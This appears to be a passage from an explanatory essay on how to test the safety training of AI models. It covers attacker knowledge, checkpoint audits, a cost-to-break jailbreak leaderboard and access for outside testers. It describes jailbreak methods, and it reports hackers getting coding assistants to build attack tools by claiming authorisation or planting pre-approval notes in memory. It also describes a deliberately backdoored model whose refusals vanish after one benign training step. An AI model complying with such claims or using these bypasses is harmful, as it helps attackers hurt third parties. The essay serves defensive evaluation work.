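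Swire distinguished traps from hidden cameras, because an intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a camera may learn nothing. Similarly, a company can keep its methods for spotting suspicious accounts secret for longer than it can hide what its model refuses, although banning an account tells its owner that somebody was watching. If an online service wants to keep part of its defences secret, its classifiers and monitoring are therefore better choices than the training recipe. Neither works like a cryptographic key, though, and attackers can beat a secret classifier by trial and error.

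### How the answer depends on the release

For a model available only through its developer's service, keeping the recipe secret is reasonable. The developer can respond to a reported jailbreak by changing a filter, so discoveries by honest testers are useful, and Park and Park's argument for making honest testing easier largely applies. But the developer can do this without publishing the recipe, by offering bounties, promising not to sue, and sharing the recipe with selected outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. Zingg and colleagues mention government audits of this kind and note that they involve less scrutiny than publication would. Publishing the recipe would let many more people look for gaps in the safety data, but they couldn't run experiments on the weights, and attackers would see the same gaps. Whether publication would do more good than harm is an open question. The developer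 should still make sure the service would stay safe if the recipe leaked.

The case for keeping the recipe secret is weak when a model's weights are public. Someone who wants harmful answers can retrain the model to stop refusing. Secrecy might slow down someone planning a prompt injection, but they already have the weights and often the base model. Secrecy also costs honest researchers the chance to trace a weakness to the data that caused it, as Goodfire did with Ai2's models. Companies that build assistants on the model could use such findings to choose better filters or a different model. Swire thought disclosure was most useful in roughly this situation, where many independent users need the information and no central authority can install the defences for them.

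A developer might still reasonably withhold material that would help attackers with something other than the released model. For example, it might withhold dangerous content that it removed from the training data, or hide the rules it uses to screen data for the next model to make poisoning harder.

Once a developer has released a fully open model, honest testing is as easy as it can be, but each weakness it uncovers will remain in the copies people have already downloaded, and repairs will mostly benefit later models. Zingg and colleagues therefore say that a developer should check a model's safety before releasing the weights, on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. Withholding the recipe once the weights are out would do little to limit the damage, because the release of the weights can't be undone.

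## How strong an attacker should a safety test assume?

A developer that keeps its training recipe secret still has to decide how much of it to give the people who test the model. Yang and colleagues argue that testers should have far more than real attackers do. Their argument, combined with Shannon's point that enemies eventually learn how a system works, has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee future attacks.
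2. Attackers' knowledge of a model tends to grow.
3. Developers can't undo some releases.
4. A tester with extra access can find today what attackers without it will find later.

If all four are true, a test that uses only the best current attacks will make a model look safer than it turns out to be. Giving the tester extra access can help correct for that.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An attack can be any of an enormous number of texts, and many people are looking for one at the same time. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks got past them.

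The second premise is true of a single model for as long as people use it. Researchers publish new attacks, employees change jobs, and nobody can take back a leaked file. But when a company replaces its model every few months, some of what attackers have learned goes out of date.

The third premise depends on the kind of release. Repairs may never reach people who run their own copies of an open-weight model. But a company that runs its own model can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

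The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because someone could accept the other three and still think that a tester with checkpoints will mostly find weaknesses that nobody else would. The best evidence against this view is that the checkpoint audit of May 2025 found SecAlign weak, and attackers without the checkpoints broke it within months. The method also works with more than one search program. When Yang and colleagues used checkpoints with a different program, BEAST, its success rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent. Still, the audit is one successful prediction about one family of defences, and checkpoints helped much less with jailbreaks.

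In principle, a model that withstands a stronger attacker will also withstand a weaker one, because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. In practice, this holds only if the testers also try simple attacks. A team that spent its whole budget on attacks guided by training checkpoints could easily miss a role-play prompt that takes no expertise to write.

### The precedent in data privacy

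Yang and colleagues cite differential privacy, as well as cryptography, as a field that tests against deliberately strong attackers. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose records go into a published statistic or a trained model. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

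P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the result is almost equally likely whether or not that person took part, so it reveals little about them. The definition doesn't limit what the attacker already knows, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has every other record in the dataset.

The reasons for assuming such an attacker, far-fetched as it sounds, resemble the premises above. Someone who publishes a statistic can't take it back, and can't know what other data people will be able to combine it with in ten years.

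Researchers also audit software that is supposed to provide this guarantee, and they let the attacker see the trained model's weights and insert the worst possible records. Suppose an auditor trains many models, half of them with a particular record, and guesses from each model whether the record was there. If the auditor guesses "yes" for 60 per cent of the models trained with the record and 1 per cent of those trained without it, then e^ε must be at least 60, so ε is at least ln 60 ≈ 4.1. Leaving sampling error aside, this result would show a bug in software that is supposed to guarantee ε = 1.

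Privacy auditors can check their results against a proof that puts an upper limit on the leak, while the audit itself puts a lower limit on it. Testers of language models have no such proof, so for alignment training they have only a lower limit. A correctly built private system can also pass the harshest audit, but no alignment-trained model is known to have withstood every attack that a well-equipped tester could try.

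### If every model fails

A test that every model fails can't help a customer choose between models or show a developer whether this year's model is better than last year's. This problem arises in practice because testers tend to succeed eventually. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute, where he works, found every frontier model vulnerable.

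The amount of work varied widely, though, which a table of passes and failures would not have shown. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

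So a tester can answer the objection by reporting effort as well as the outcome, even when the attacker is strong. Two models might both fail a checkpoint audit, but breaking one might take ten times as many search steps as breaking the other.

### What real attackers type

People who want to misuse a model may not use sophisticated methods. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of logs of hackers' conversations with AI models. Programming assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep these logs on the user's computer, and the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

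Talos found that users usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no elaborate encodings or other advanced tricks. One user asked for a tool that floods websites with traffic and claimed to be testing a home network. The model wrote the tool and began to object only later, when the user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another user, who was building a chatbot to defraud people, stored a note in the assistant's permanent memory that all targets were approved in advance, so every new session began with that claim. The makers of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents and described each job in neutral words, so that no single request looked like an attack.

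These logs are good evidence of what works, but weaker evidence of what attackers can do. They come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. Someone who succeeds by claiming to own a server has no reason to try anything harder, so the logs can't show what they would do if the claim stopped working. When one user's model refused, the user switched to an uncensored model.

The logs are also mostly about hacking, where malicious requests are unusually hard for models to identify because honest security testers make the same ones. Some models did ask for proof of authorisation. A plausible excuse would be harder to invent for a request about nerve agents. All of these users were misusing their own assistants, whereas a prompt injection has to work on someone else's.

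The Talos analysis therefore supports starting with the tests that take the least effort. If a model will attack a server for anyone who claims to own the server, a checkpoint audit is of little use to its developer until that is fixed.

### Measuring what it costs to break a model

An attack that exists may still be too expensive for anyone to find, as SecAlign's designers could argue about the suffixes found with checkpoints. Testers can address this possibility by measuring the expense. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI made its July 2026 estimates for four leading closed models.

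They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. One block presents the request as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical manual, for example, and others add a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question. The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. For each model and domain, they tested in three stages:

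1. Try every combination on 8 requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Run what remains on the domain's full set of 72 requests. A combination that works on at least 75 per cent of them counts as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
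|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The true counts of successful jailbreaks are probably higher, because in a sample that people also checked, the automatic graders missed 23.6 per cent of the successes and counted only 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes.

The cost in the table is the total amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first:

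cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried,

with a further correction when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Biology is the exception, at more than $14,200 for all four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works reliably in at least one domain, and none did so on Grok in biology.

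The $14,000 figure is a statistical limit, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. If n random combinations all fail, the share that would work is, with 95 per cent confidence, below −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. For 1,000 combinations, that is 0.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues converted such a limit into dollars.

The limit applies only to combinations of these 67 blocks. The paper left out all adaptive attacks, including GCG, because running a separate search against each live model would have cost too much. It acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The figures for Claude and GPT therefore exclude the attacks most likely to beat those models.

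Cost also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. For Grok, 6.3 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. The shares for Gemini were 1.8 and 46 per cent. The expert knew which tricks tend to work, but hadn't tailored them to any of the models and presumably had no access to their recipes. A cost to break is therefore as incomplete as an attack success rate unless the tester also states who is attacking.

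The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully. Without screening, the median estimate across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the leaderboard is much better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

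Costs can also fall after the test. If the price of a search halved every year, one that costs $14,000 today would cost about $440 in five years. A closed model will probably have been retired by then, but copies of an open-weight model could still be in use. This makes the first and third premises relevant again, so a high cost today doesn't settle how strong an attacker to assume.

### What a black-box test can't guarantee

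Developers update their models, and customers often train them further on their own data. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, even with unlimited questions, can guarantee that a model will still behave well after an update.

The proof relies on different weights being able to produce identical outputs. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output for an input x is w₂w₁x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output equal to x, so nobody could tell the two models apart by querying them. But a training step adjusts each weight in proportion to the other. To a first approximation, the product then changes in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the same small step changes the second model's output about fifty times as much.

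With many weights, someone can control the direction of the change as well as its size. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, someone can arrange the weights so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way can grow with its number of weights.

They then built models with this flaw. They trained a version of Llama 3.2 3B to refuse harmful requests, but to start complying after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. A grading model rated 95 per cent of the altered model's replies to one set of harmful requests as safe before that step, and 9 per cent afterwards. The original Llama stayed above 97 per cent after the same step. The flaw was less reliable when the update used different data. After a step on school mathematics problems,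 92 per cent of the altered model's replies were still rated safe.

Bakman and colleagues created this weakness deliberately and don't claim that it appears in normal training. Their result shows a limit on what a black-box test can guarantee, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models are about to fail. It matters most to someone who downloads a model from a supplier they don't trust and then trains it further. A tester who has the weights can't try every possible update, but can at least apply the ones that the developer or its customers are planning and test the model again.

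### What testers get today

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are worried about. This standard assumes a realistic attacker, whereas Kerckhoffs's principle assumes one who knows everything but the key. But developers must also test their safeguards against jailbreaks and hostile retraining, and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, which would be difficult without thinking about attackers who know more than today's.

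The code is fairly generous to testers, whether they work for the developer or for an outside organisation. Where appropriate, they should get:

- the model's internal activations, gradients and reasoning
- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases

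The provisions on testing don't mention intermediate checkpoints. The version with the fewest safeguards might be a useful starting point for an audit, but only if the developer built the finished model from it. The code also requires developers to bring in qualified outside testers, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable.

Outside testers often get much less than this. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that many can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes along with its reasoning. Testers also tend to have days instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.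 The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, and the highest includes gradients, permission to retrain the model and comprehensive information about how the developer built it. They recommend the highest level when a model is a large step up in capability, or when the decision to release it depends on the results.

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer have the least access. FAR.AI tested all four models on its leaderboard through the interfaces the companies sell to customers. It could give the companies its full results before publication, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers generally have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak.

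Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about the access they give testers. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who can retrain a model and examine its safety classifiers will learn things that would help attackers if leaked. Testers who work for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another. Sharing checkpoints adds to the risk because the early ones have the weakest safeguards. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has matched types of access to the risks they create, but cautions that its list is incomplete.

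This objection applies to sending checkpoints to outsiders, not to using them in a test. The developer's own staff can run a checkpoint audit without giving anyone new a copy. An outside tester could also write the search program for the developer to run on its own machines, since the search needs only the results of calculations on each checkpoint, not the files. The tester would then have to trust that the developer had loaded the right models. Charnock and colleagues describe other precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a tester does and secure rooms at the company's offices. The attacks the audit finds will also need protection.

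### A test plan in five levels

A safety test can cover attackers of several strengths. For example, a company that has trained a model to ignore instructions planted in email can repeat the same test, giving the attackers more information or access each time.

| Level | What the attackers gain | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An ordinary account | How often an outsider succeeds with a stated budget |
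| Defence known | The design of the filters, prompts and other protections | How much of the protection depends on hiding that design |
| Weights | The finished model, and the base model if possible | What would happen if the weights leaked or the company released them |
| Recipe | The alignment data, method and settings | How much a former employee's knowledge would add |
| Checkpoints | Copies saved during alignment training | Whether the model has weaknesses that the other attacks missed |

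The company should use the same test cases, definition of success and budget at every level, so that only the attackers' knowledge and access differ. It also needs enough cases, because if no attack succeeds in 50, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, by the calculation that FAR.AI used. With 300 cases, the upper limit is about 1 per cent. A checkpoint audit cost $3.40 per prompt in one of the smaller tests by Yang and colleagues, so 300 cases would cost about $1,000 at that rate.

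The black-box attackers should start with the simplest methods, such as an email that claims to come from the company's security team, then combine publicly known tricks, and then run an adaptive search. They should get only the feedback that a real outsider would get. At the next level, the company tells them how the filters work and lets them try again.

Attackers who have the weights can use gradients. They can also train the model further on ordinary data and repeat the earlier tests. If the company is also testing for jailbreaks, it should measure how much retraining it takes to remove the refusals.

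No comparison yet shows how much knowing the alignment recipe helps an attacker. The company should run one between two red teams, giving the recipe to only one of them. It should do this once with both teams having the weights and once with neither having them.

The checkpoint audit comes last. The company should then take each attack that works on the finished model and run it on the complete product with every filter on. If a filter blocks the attack, the model still has the weakness, but an outsider would also need to get past the filter to exploit it.

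Comparing the levels is more informative than any single result. Suppose the attackers succeed in 3 per cent of cases with black-box access, 4 per cent once they know the defence, 20 per cent with the weights, 21 per cent with the recipe and 80 per cent with checkpoints. Hiding the design and the recipe then gives the company almost no protection, while guarding the weights gives it a lot. The attacks that use checkpoints also expose many weaknesses that ordinary searches miss, and a better search might find them. If the rate had jumped from 3 to 40 per cent when the attackers learned how the filters worked, the company would be relying on security through obscurity.

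A published report of such a test should include:

- the exact version of the model, the date and which filters were on
- what the attackers knew and had at each level, and which levels the company skipped
- the number of queries, the computing power, the working hours and the feedback they received
- the number of cases, the definition of success and the margin of error
- how often the same attacks worked with the defence removed, and how much the defence interferes with ordinary tasks
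- the cost of each success or, if nothing worked, the highest success rate that the number of cases can't rule out

The company can publish all of this without revealing the recipe or any working attack. When it next updates the model, it should repeat at least the black-box tests, because the old results apply only to the old version.
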